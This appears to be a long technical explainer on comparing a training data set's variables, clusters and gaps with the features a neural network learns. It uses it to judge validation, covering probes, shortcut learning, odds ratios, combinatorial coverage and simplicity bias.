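# Comparing the structure of a training data set with the features a neural network learns, and what the comparison means for validation

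## What the comparison asks and why validation needs it

A neural network is a program that uses a very large number of adjustable weights to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. Developers collect a training data set, in which each example usually has a label giving the right answer, and an automatic procedure changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit the labels.

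A training data set has structure. Chest X-rays, for example, vary in patient age, disease and scanner make. Similar images form clusters, and some combinations, such as a rare disease on a new scanner, hardly occur. Training creates another structure inside the network, in the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers compare the two to find out which parts of the data's structure the network has learned and which it has not.

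One reason to make this comparison is validation, the gathering of evidence that a trained system will do its job under the conditions of its intended use. Safety standards use the word in roughly that sense, but in machine learning it often has a narrower meaning. *Federated Learning* (2025) describes a basic form of validation that computes a model's average error on data points outside the training set. A network can pass that check and still fail to do its job under the conditions of its intended use.

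### From an input to a list of numbers

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and returns another. For an image, the first list holds the pixels' brightness. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes an ordinary layer as x ↦ σ(Wx + b). W is a table of weights, and each row gives one weighted sum of the inputs. The numbers in b shift those sums up or down. The layer then applies σ, a fixed nonlinear function, to each result separately. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

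Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness 0.8 and 0.2. Let the rows of W be (1, −1) and (0.5, 0.5), and let b be (0, −0.2). The weighted sums are 0.6 and 0.5. Adding b gives 0.6 and 0.3, which ReLU leaves unchanged because both are positive. If the two pixels are swapped, the layer returns 0 and 0.3. The first output depends on how much brighter the first pixel is than the second, and the second output depends only on the total brightness.

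The list (0.6, 0.3) is the layer's activation vector, also called its hidden representation of the input. "Hidden" means that the layer lies between the network's input and output. Real layers return hundreds or thousands of numbers, and you can think of each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

A property lies along a *direction* in this space if the property increases as the point moves that way. Projection measures the property by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding the products. Levine's example is a language model that has just processed "The keys on the table". If some weighted sum of its activations at the last word exceeds a threshold whenever the subject is plural, that sum indicates grammatical number.

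The direction need not line up with any single position in the list. A layer can hold more properties than it has dimensions if their directions are only nearly at right angles, though the properties then interfere a little. Levine draws five directions in a plane, spread like the points of a pentagon. When two neighbouring properties are both present at strength 1, the reading for the first is 1.31 instead of 1.

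How far networks store properties as straight directions is an open question. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the success of simple linear readouts as evidence that networks do this. They also list properties that networks lay out in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways, and they treat the linear account as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A search for straight directions can therefore miss properties that the network represents in other ways.

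### Two meanings of "feature"

The literature uses the word "feature" both for properties of the data and for structures inside the network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, call the shape, texture and colour of a drawn object its features. These are properties of the input, and each could be a column in a table describing the data. For Barez and colleagues, a feature is a geometric structure in the space of activations that must both predict a concept and influence the network's behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a looser definition, in which any subspace of the representation is a feature and whether it means anything is a separate question. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, concede that a satisfying formal definition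 does not yet exist.

The word "feature" is ambiguous here, since "the colour feature" could mean that the photographs vary in colour, that a layer tracks colour, or that the output depends on it. Using two terms avoids the problem. A *data variable* is a property that differs between examples in the data set, whether or not anyone has labelled it. A *learned feature* is a property of inputs that the hidden representation tracks, often as a direction. The comparison matches data variables with learned features, and either may have no match.

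### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Developers normally set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part they held out. This catches a network that has only memorised its examples, but it is much less reliable at catching one that has learned the wrong rule.

A camera might sort plastic caps into two bins, one for round caps and one for square caps. The training set has 500 red round caps and 500 blue square caps, and the held-out set has 100 more of each. One network learns to sort the caps by shape and another learns to sort them by colour, and the factory later changes its paint.

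| Images | Sorts by shape | Sorts by colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training images | 100% | 100% |
| 200 held-out images | 100% | 100% |
| 200 in use, both shapes in both colours equally | 100% | 50% |
| 200 in use, colours swapped | 100% | 0% |

Even a held-out set of a million images would not break the tie, because it would still contain no red squares. Colour and shape are perfectly correlated in the data, which means there are no red squares or blue rounds, and a random split reproduces this in the test set. Hermann and Lampinen note that many real data sets have training and validation examples from the same distribution, so they matched the correlations across the two sets in their own experiments.

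*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons in the other two corners. At least three features distinguished the two classes: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and location. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than random guessing when location no longer indicated the class.

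Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut and give a more worrying example. A network that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition of a shortcut. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training but not in deployment, the spurious part adds information about the answer that the core part doesn't give. The caps fall just outside this definition because shape already determines the label, so colour adds no information, yet a network may still sort by colour. A looser definition, which covers both cases, is that a shortcut is a variable that predicts the label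 in the training data but not reliably in deployment.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) draw a general conclusion from this sort of case in *You Are What You Eat*. Two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs. Theirs is a position paper, and much of the chain it describes, from data to internal structure to behaviour, still lacks a theory, but the caps example is enough to show the basic point.

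Where possible, the right remedy is to photograph some red squares. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does the equivalent for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, each task comes with a particular irrelevant visual cue, and in the test, tasks appear with cues from other tasks. The researchers count how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the instructed one, which distinguishes reliance on the cue from clumsiness.

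Crossed tests have two limits, though. They only cover variables that someone already suspects, and the number of combinations grows quickly as variables are added. Twenty variables with two values each give 1,048,576 combinations, far more than most projects can collect.

Inspecting the data also doesn't settle which shortcuts a network took. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers trained sound classifiers on recordings with a background sound that hinted at the class, then tested them with and without it. The background helped the classifiers for birds with wind and cars with male speech, but the classifier for dogs with a clock showed no sign of benefiting from it. The data offered a shortcut that this network apparently didn't use, and only examining the network itself could reveal that.

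### Three questions about a variable

With the caps in hand, the questions that organise the comparison are easy to state.

A network *encodes* a variable, such as shape, if one can read that variable from the network's hidden representation. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the frozen activations.

Part of the comparison is how the network arranges the variable relative to others. If colour and shape have separate directions, the network can represent a red square it has never seen by combining "red" and "square", and later layers can read its shape as they would a blue square's. If a single direction instead runs from "red and round" to "blue and square", the red square lands somewhere in the middle, and we can't predict which bin it will go into. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the positions of features relative to one another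 seem to reflect what the features mean and do, and that a list of features leaves these positions out.

To find out whether the network uses the variable, researchers have to change or remove the information inside the network and see whether the output changes. A successful readout is not enough because, as Joshi and colleagues argue, a probe measures an association. A claim about use is a claim about the effect of an intervention, and evidence for an association does not justify it.

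*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in neuroscience, where the question of how the brain recognises objects gradually split into narrower questions about what the brain represents, how it organises that information, and how the information comes to guide behaviour. The paper cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

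### Chance level and AUROC

A score means little unless it is compared with the *chance level*, the score that guessing would earn. With seven equally common shapes, the chance level is one in seven, or 14.3%. When classes are unequal, a trivial strategy can score high. If 90% of X-rays show healthy patients, a classifier that always answers "healthy" is right 90% of the time.

A probe that beats chance also doesn't show that training taught the network anything. Hermann and Lampinen drew large letters made of small copies of other letters, with 23 possible answers, so chance was 4.3%. A probe on one layer of an untrained network with random weights could identify either the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time. Some of the input's structure survives almost any processing, so a feature should count as "encoded" only if a probe reads it more accurately than it would from suitable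 baselines, such as an untrained network.

Many studies, especially medical ones, report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for classifiers that give each case a score for one of two classes. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* defines it as the share of all possible pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case has the higher score. If three ill patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.3, there are six pairs. Only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

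AUROC does not depend on where one sets the threshold between the classes. It also does not account for how serious each kind of mistake is, which is one reason why *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) considers it an incomplete measure. Nor can it reveal a fault that the data used to calculate it do not expose. The network that sorts caps by colour has an AUROC of 1 on the held-out images but 0.5 on the evenly mixed caps, if ties count as half.

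### What a comparison can find

Comparing the developers' list of data variables with what the network encodes and uses sorts the variables into several categories. These categories overlap, since a variable can be both missing from the list and unused by the network.

| Finding | With the caps | Consequence for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Listed and encoded | Shape is on the list and a probe reads it | The information is available; whether the network uses it is still open |
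| Listed but missing | Shape is on the list, but no probe beats the baseline | Serious if the task needs the variable, otherwise harmless or welcome |
| Encoded but never listed | A layer tracks the glare of a lamp that stood over the red caps | Someone has to identify it and check whether it is a shortcut |
| Encoded but unused | A probe reads colour, but erasing colour does not change the sorting | No direct effect on the output under the conditions of the test |

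Hermann and Lampinen deliberately created a case close to "listed but missing". They trained networks on images in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour could be read from the networks almost perfectly, but shape was much less readable, and in some layers of one network it was less readable than before training. As in this case, a feature is usually "missing" only to a degree.

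In the pneumonia case, the network could easily have encoded the hospital without anyone having listed it, since a list of age, sex and diagnosis would not contain it. Unlisted features can also be harmless. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. A person might add digit by digit and carry, but the network used a method built from waves (a Fourier transform). Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and no sensible list drawn up beforehand would have included it.

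There are many examples of networks that encode information without using it. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), probes read many task variables from a network that solves Sudoku and mazes, but removing the matching directions often had little more effect than removing random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in networks that count objects in images, the count was easy to read from certain final-layer vectors that no longer affected the answer.

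The counting study also found the reverse in the middle layers, where swapping the vectors for objects flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a variable is irrelevant, and a validation team takes a risk if it drops a variable from its tests on that basis.

Whether a mismatch between the list and the network is a fault depends on the network's job. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to recognise shape alone, with colour and texture unrelated to the label, colour and texture became harder to read than in the untrained network, though still not impossible. Losing colour information is desirable in a machine that sorts caps by shape, but a defect in one that sorts them by colour. A close match can also be worrying, for example if the variable that matches is the make of an X-ray scanner.

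## List the variables, clusters and gaps in the data

The comparison starts with an inventory of the data, made before anyone looks inside the network, because people who already know what a network learned tend to look for the same things in the data. The inventory lists the variables and their links to the label, groups similar examples, and records which combinations of values are rare or absent.

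### Finding the variables

Labelled variables, such as the diagnoses attached to chest X-rays, are easy to list because the developers had to record them to train the network. Many other variables are recorded but not used in training. Medical images are usually stored in a format called DICOM, which attaches a header of technical details to each image. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* (Cushnan, Bennett and colleagues, 2021) describes a UK collection of scans from patients who took a COVID-19 test. The researchers read each scanner's maker and model, and the date of the scan, from the DICOM headers.

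Recorded details that look irrelevant belong on the list too. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, audited 25,331 images of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign. For each variable, they measured how much information it gives about the label, and how well a separate network, trained only for that purpose, could predict the variable from the image. Image height, image width and year of collection ranked highest on the two measures together, ahead of age, sex and skin colour. Image size can stand in for the camera or the clinic, even though it has nothing to do with cancer. They had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, so some trace of the original size or camera must have remained in the pictures.

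Unrecorded variables are harder to find. The best places to start are the people who collected the data and the examples themselves. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the detector that learned to recognise hospitals. A second network identified whether a portable X-ray came from one hospital's wards or its emergency department, and was right on all 6,254 test images. The researchers worked out afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that the archive held the emergency scans in inverted colours, with air in white. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

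*BiasEdit* (2026) describes an automatic method for image sets too large to inspect by hand. A model that handles both images and text lists the attributes of every picture, and a statistical test then flags those associated with a label. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) argue that such descriptions vary in detail and use different words for the same thing. Their tool instead passes the images through CLIP, a separately trained model of images and text. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, then splits CLIP's activations into recurring visual concepts. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they report that about 75% of the leatherback turtle images show a beach and only 15% are underwater.

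### Measuring the link to the label

The next step is to count how often each variable's values occur with each label. Suppose a data set has 100 scans from portable machines and 100 from fixed ones.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Portable | 80 | 20 |
| Fixed | 20 | 80 |

The odds of disease are 80 to 20, or 4, on portable scans and 20 to 80, or 0.25, on fixed ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 16. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and 1/16 would mean an equally strong association in the opposite direction. Analysts often take logarithms, which turns 16 and 1/16 into values that differ only in sign.

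An empty cell can make the odds ratio formula divide by zero, as it does for the plastic caps, which include no red squares or blue rounds. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* by adding 0.5 to every cell. Doing the same for the 1,000 training caps would give an odds ratio of about a million. The researchers built such tables for 24 patient attributes against 10 X-ray findings, splitting continuous attributes like age at the median, and later used the ratios to predict which attributes a classifier would depend on.

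Odds ratios in real data sets can be very large. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, an odds ratio of about 43. Ranking the test X-rays from these two sources by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. In the UK COVID-19 collection, the link between region and COVID-19 status was even stronger. The Midlands supplied 1,638 positive patients and 131 negative ones, while the East of England supplied 272 positive and 1,862 negative, for an odds ratio of about 86. Most of the Midlands positives came from one site, and most of the East of England negatives came from another.

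The ratio alone doesn't show why scanner and disease are linked. Portable machines are used for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so the link exists in hospitals as well as in the data. Zech and colleagues also mention that their method labelled a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility, so differences in labelling may account for part of the ratio of 43. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether a variable is legitimate evidence or a likely shortcut.

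Incomplete records can reverse an odds ratio. Cushnan and colleagues found the word "portable" in the headers of 78 COVID-positive and 49 COVID-negative X-ray studies, which gives an odds ratio of 1.59. They suspected operators often forgot to enter it, so they counted every study from the eight scanner models that had ever been marked as portable. The counts rose to 795 positive and 927 negative, and the odds ratio fell to 0.83.

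### Which numbers to cluster

Clustering can find groups that nobody has named. The algorithm puts together examples whose lists of numbers are close to each other, so the result depends on which numbers describe each example.

One choice is the raw input, which for an image means the brightness of its pixels. The result then does not depend on a trained model, and gross differences, such as inverted colours, are likely to stand out. But pixel distance is a poor guide to content. Moving a cap slightly across the picture changes many pixels, while two different caps in the same place under the same lamp may have almost the same pixel values.

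The alternative is to cluster *embeddings*, the activation vectors that a separate pretrained model such as CLIP produces for the images. This is more likely to group beach images together, whatever the exact arrangement of sand and sea. But embeddings can miss distinctions that the pretrained model never learned. A model trained mostly on web photographs, for example, may barely separate two lung diseases. It makes sense to run both kinds of clustering and look at examples from any cluster that appears in only one.

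The audited network's own activations can't serve as a third choice, because they don't describe the data independently. Suppose the cap sorter has learned colour and lost shape. Clustering its activations would produce a red group and a blue group, and would not reveal that shape varies. If the auditor then compared these clusters with the network, they would match perfectly, but the match would mean nothing because the clusters came from the network itself. Zech and colleagues report that hospital was a larger source of variation than pneumonia in their image data, but they measured this in features taken from a trained network. Their result describes how that network arranges X-rays, so it belongs on the network's side of the comparison.

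The same problem affects audits that use a network's mistakes to find faults in the data. Choi and Lim give the example of birds that mostly appear against the ocean. If the test set has no birds away from the ocean, the network's mistakes will not reveal the skew. Drenkow and colleagues add that being able to read a variable from a trained network does not show that the data are biased, because the task may need that variable even when the data are balanced.

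A pretrained model is also not independent if the developers built the audited network from it. For example, if they made their cap sorter by training CLIP further, CLIP's embeddings are not independent of the sorter.

### Drawing the grid of combinations

To find the gaps, one can draw a grid with a cell for every combination of values. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, describe such grids with two numbers: *n*, the number of values that each of two variables can take, and *k*, the number of combinations in which each value appears. With four shapes, four colours and *k* = 2, the grid could look like this:

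| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | seen | seen | – | – |
| Square | – | seen | seen | – |
| Triangle | – | – | seen | seen |
| Star | seen | – | – | seen |

Every shape and every colour occurs in training, but only 8 of the 16 cells are filled. Adding more images doesn't necessarily fill the rest. In Uselis and colleagues' example, each filled cell contains objects in 8 positions and 12 rotations, but all 768 images fall in the same 8 cells. Finding out whether a network can handle the empty cells requires testing it on those combinations.

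As with crossed tests, adding variables soon makes the grid too large to fill. Twelve variables with four values each give 16,777,216 cells. Even a two-variable grid can be mostly empty. Uselis and colleagues plotted nouns against adjectives in LAION-400M, a very large set of captioned web images, and found that plausible combinations such as "melted apple" occur rarely or never. Some cells are empty because the combination is impossible, and those should be removed before the gaps are counted.

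### Covering pairs and triples instead

Software testers have long had the same problem, and they handle it by counting smaller combinations. Twelve variables with four values each have 66 pairs of variables, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 1,056 pairs of values to cover and 14,080 triples. A single example covers 66 of the pairs.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines *t*-way coverage as the fraction of valid combinations of *t* values that occur in the data. For example, a data set with four yes/no variables and the four examples 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111 contains 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values (79%), 15 of the 32 triples (47%) and 4 of the 16 full combinations (25%).

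A stricter measure, which Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call simple coverage in *Measuring Test Quality with Combinatorial Coverage*, counts a pair of variables only if all four of its value combinations occur. In the same four examples, two of the six pairs pass, so the score is 33%. Auditors should therefore state which measure they used.

A test set can cover most pairs but a much smaller share of larger combinations. Kuhn and colleagues describe a set of 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. The US standards institute NIST reports on its *coverage examples* page that these tests covered 94% of pairs, 83% of triples, 67% of four-way combinations and 54% of five-way combinations.

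For training data, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring how often each combination occurs, as well as whether it occurs. In software testing, one test is usually enough to reveal a fault, because the fault usually appears whenever the combination that triggers it does. But a network adjusts its weights over many examples, and they argue that a combination that appears only once may have no noticeable effect. In their pilot study, which used one data set and classical learning algorithms, uneven frequencies sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect.

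Coverage is also useful for comparing two data sets. Cody and colleagues calculate the share of value combinations in a target set that never occur in the training set. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by its digit, whether the digit has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and which of 25 regions of a separate network's compressed space it falls into. When the digits were rotated by 30 degrees, accuracy was 76% on images whose pairs of values all occurred in training and 51% on images with at least one new pair.

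At 90 degrees, however, overall accuracy had fallen to 17%, even though only 9% of the value pairs were new. Rotation was not on the list, and only the region variable was meant to change with it. Without that variable, coverage had no correlation with error. A high coverage score is therefore weak evidence that the network will perform well if the list omits a variable that changes when the network is used.

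### Counting in text corpora

A language model's training text has no ready-made columns for shape and colour, so researchers count words, phrases and sources. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) provide tools for this and apply them to ten large collections. Their search tool uses an index that lists the documents containing each word, so an auditor can look up how many mention "France", how many mention "Paris" and how many mention both. With the total number of documents, these counts fill a two-by-two table like the one for scanners.

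Other counts require a pass through the whole collection. The tool counts items exactly when there are few possible values, as with website names. When there are too many values to hold in memory, it replaces each item with a short code, called a hash, and counts the codes. Two different items occasionally share a code, so the counts are slightly inaccurate.

Developers cut text into sequences of fixed length for training, so two terms in the same document, such as "France" and "Paris", may end up in different sequences. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore counted about 10,000 terms within the training sequences of the OLMo models, and found that whole-document counts were slightly too high. They used the counts to study how often two terms must occur together before a model represents the link between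 them in a simple linear form.

Newer tools handle larger collections and longer queries. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made 46 terabytes of internet text searchable for exact strings, with an index 44% of the size of the text. *FindMyText* (2026) checks whether all or part of a document occurs in a collection, and takes about 0.4 seconds to search 171 million texts. All of these tools match wording rather than meaning, so a search for "Paris" also finds Paris, Texas, and misses "the French capital".

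### Where the inventory goes wrong

Labels can be too coarse. Drenkow and colleagues merged seven skin diagnoses into malignant and benign, so each label covers several conditions, or *subclasses*. A subclass can be almost absent from the data even when its class looks well covered. The inventory should therefore keep the finest labels available, even if training uses coarser ones. Where finer labels don't exist, clustering within each class may reveal the subclasses. Labels can also be wrong. The labels in the COVID-19 collection came from swab tests, and Cushnan and colleagues cite estimates that these detect between 71% and 98% of infections, so some patients labelled negative were infected.

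Repeated examples make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 80 diseased portable scans in the earlier table came from 8 patients, with ten scans each, and every other scan came from a different person. Counting patients instead of scans reduces the 80 to 8 and the odds ratio from 16 to 1.6.

Kim and colleagues had 230,697 images from 60,518 patients, and sicker patients tended to have more images. When they recalculated their odds ratios with one random image per patient, the order of the ratios changed somewhat (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 means the same order). They kept the image counts as their main measure because the classifier works on images. Both counts are worth recording because the number of images describes what the network trained on, and the number of patients indicates how far the pattern is likely to hold for other people.

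Text has the same problem on a larger scale. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in two of the collections they studied, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. A phrase that occurs a million times may come from one page that many sites copied, and a tight cluster may consist of documents made from a single template.

The training data is often unavailable. Elazar and colleagues noted in 2023 that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their data. An auditor can do the counts on a public data set of similar origin instead, but then has to assume that the two data sets are alike. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can also use a method from Merullo and colleagues, which estimates how often a term occurred in training from how the model represents facts about it. Their estimates were roughly right even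 for a model with different training data. But such estimates come from the model under audit, so they are circular in the same way as clustering its activations, and can't provide an independent description of the data to compare with the model's features.

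## Work out which variables the network is likely to represent

An inventory lists the variables a network could learn, but some will be easier to find in the trained network than others. Predicting which ones will stand out is more useful before measuring than after, because almost any result can look reasonable in hindsight. The prediction depends mainly on how strongly a variable is linked to the outputs, how easily the network can extract it from the input, and how often it occurs.

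### Strong patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the order of learning exactly for a simplified network. Their deep linear network has a hidden layer but leaves out the nonlinear function σ. One table of weights turns the input x into hidden activations and a second turns those into outputs, so the network computes W²W¹x (the superscripts are labels, not powers). Multiplying the two tables gives a single table that produces the same outputs, so the hidden layer doesn't expand what the network can compute. It does change how the network learns.

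If the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, the *input-output correlation matrix* is the only property of the data that affects learning. Each entry in this matrix is the average product of one input and one output over the training examples. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into *modes*. Each mode pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs, and its singular value, s, measures how strongly the two vary together.

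Suppose a network has two uncorrelated inputs. The first is +1 for animals and −1 for plants, and the second is +1 for species that live in water and −1 for those that live on land. The network has to predict ten properties, each also +1 or −1. The first input determines nine of them, such as whether the species can move, and the second determines one. The correlation matrix has nine 1s in the first input's column and one 1 in the second's. This gives two modes, with singular values √9 = 3 and √1 = 1.

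When training starts from small random weights, the strength that the network has acquired for a mode by time t is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the mode's small starting strength, and τ is a constant that sets the unit of time. With a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, the modes reach these percentages of their final strength:

| Time | Strong mode (s = 3) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Either mode, no hidden layer |
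|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

With a hidden layer, each mode stays near zero for a while and then rises steeply. This takes a time of (τ/s) ln(s/a₀), about 2.7 for the strong mode and 6.9 for the weak one. Without a hidden layer, both modes grow at the same pace. If the developers stop training the network with the hidden layer at time 2, it predicts nine properties almost perfectly, but its output for the tenth is only 5% of the correct size.

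Broad distinctions tend to have larger singular values than fine ones because they affect more properties. In the hierarchical data of Saxe and colleagues, the network separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally individual species. An auditor can therefore expect classes to appear before subclasses. Before it learns the subclasses, the network can make mistakes that appear in no training example. For a while it predicts, to some degree, that salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon are animals but not yet how fish differ from birds.

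Networks never learn some weak patterns. Saxe and colleagues analysed a category of K items that share L properties, hidden in a noisy table of N items and M properties. The network learns the category only if R × KL/√(NM) is greater than 1, where R measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside. If the properties occur in 60% of cases inside the category and 20% outside, R is 1. Then, in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, the value for a category of 40 items that share 40 properties is 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 30 items the value is 0.95, and the network learns nothing about the category. A network can fail to learn a small subclass for the same reason.

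The exact formulas need linear layers, small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. The same three researchers' earlier paper, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), notes that in general the result depends on these input correlations too. It also depends on the training objective. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the theory to a simplified language model and shows that reweighting the errors can make the network learn all the modes at once. For real networks, the theory suggests an order of learning but can't give training times.

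*A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2022) also ties learning to the structure of the inputs, in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It treats an image as a collection of patterns, a few of which decide the label. The network first finds rough versions of those patterns, then improves them, and then learns to classify with them. If the patterns instead occur independently, each in half of the images, no efficient algorithm in a broad family that includes ordinary training can do even slightly better than guessing on all such tasks.

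*Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) studies inputs in which many measurements are noisy copies of a few hidden variables, like groups of genes that switch on together. If the signal is strong enough, the number of examples the network needs barely grows with the number of measurements. The proof requires every hidden variable to contribute more than a vanishing share of the total signal, so it doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a variable that appears in only a few pixels. A network may still learn such a variable, as the pneumonia detector did with the metal token.

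### Some variables are easy to read before training

In Saxe and colleagues' theory, every input is equally easy for the network to use. But in an image, a single pixel can reveal an object's colour, while its shape depends on many pixels together. Hermann and Lampinen tested the effect of such differences in a controlled study.

Their Trifeature data set combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 images of each combination. Their Navon data set contains the large letters made of small letters described earlier. They counted the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of the variables. Then they froze each network and trained a linear probe to read every variable from its upper layers.

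They also ran the probes on untrained networks. A probe could already read either letter far above chance from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the last layer that applies the same small filters all over the image. On the Trifeature images, colour was the easiest variable to read from an untrained network, followed by shape and then texture.

Training made the target variable easier to read from the network, unless its score was already at the maximum, and partly suppressed the other variables. When two variables predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. Testing an untrained network therefore takes little compute and can be used to predict which of two equally useful variables a trained one will favour.

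In another experiment, one variable determined the label and a second matched it in 10% to 90% of the images. Each variable had ten values, so a 10% match meant no association. The second variable was generally as hard to read from the network after training as before, or harder, and this hardly changed as the correlation rose. It became slightly easier to read than before training only at 90%. So if the data also contain a perfect predictor of the label, a large odds ratio in the inventory is weak evidence that training will strengthen a variable.

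Hermann and Lampinen then tested the trade-off between how easy a variable is to compute and how reliably it predicts the label. They trained a small network on lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list encoded an easy variable that a single weighted sum could compute. The other half encoded a harder one based on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. Neither bit alone gives any information about the answer, so no weighted sum can compute it. The hard variable matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did.

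When the easy variable matched the label 80% of the time, the network already used it more than the more reliable one. Probes could read the easy variable fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could read the hard one reliably only if the network relied on it. More flexible, nonlinear probes did little better.

### Simplicity bias

Researchers call this tendency to learn simple rules *simplicity bias*. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises two well-known demonstrations. Kalimeris and colleagues found that, early in training, a linear classifier could account for most of what a network had learned. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which one variable separated the classes with a single cut and another separated them with several. The networks relied more on the first variable, even when it left a narrower gap between the classes.

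Simplicity has no single definition. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent, such as how smoothly the output varies with the input and how many linear pieces make up the function, so an auditor should say how they measured it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses the more practical idea of *availability*, how easily a network can extract a variable, and varies it separately from *predictivity*, how reliably the variable indicates the label. A network can favor a more available variable over a more predictive one, and the paper's theory implies that some shortcut bias is inevitable in networks with one hidden ReLU layer.

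In practice, a shortcut's availability is hard to separate from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates availability from a mathematical approximation of the network, and the estimate rises with that correlation. The estimate also misses a shortcut that the network learns later than another one, so the network may still learn a shortcut with a low estimate.

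The amount of data can change which variable a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. Correcting a rule that is right 80% of the time takes about 0.72 bits per example, and correcting one that is right 90% of the time takes about 0.47. If the more accurate rule takes 100 more bits to state, it gives the shorter description only after about 400 examples. With 256 examples, the number Hermann and Lampinen used, it would save only about 65 bits on corrections, which is less than the extra 100 bits needed to state it.

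The 100-bit figure is invented, and it is unknown whether more examples would have changed that network's choice. But on a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that as the training data grew, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex variables in the order the calculation predicts. A prediction made for a small pilot data set may therefore be wrong for the full one.

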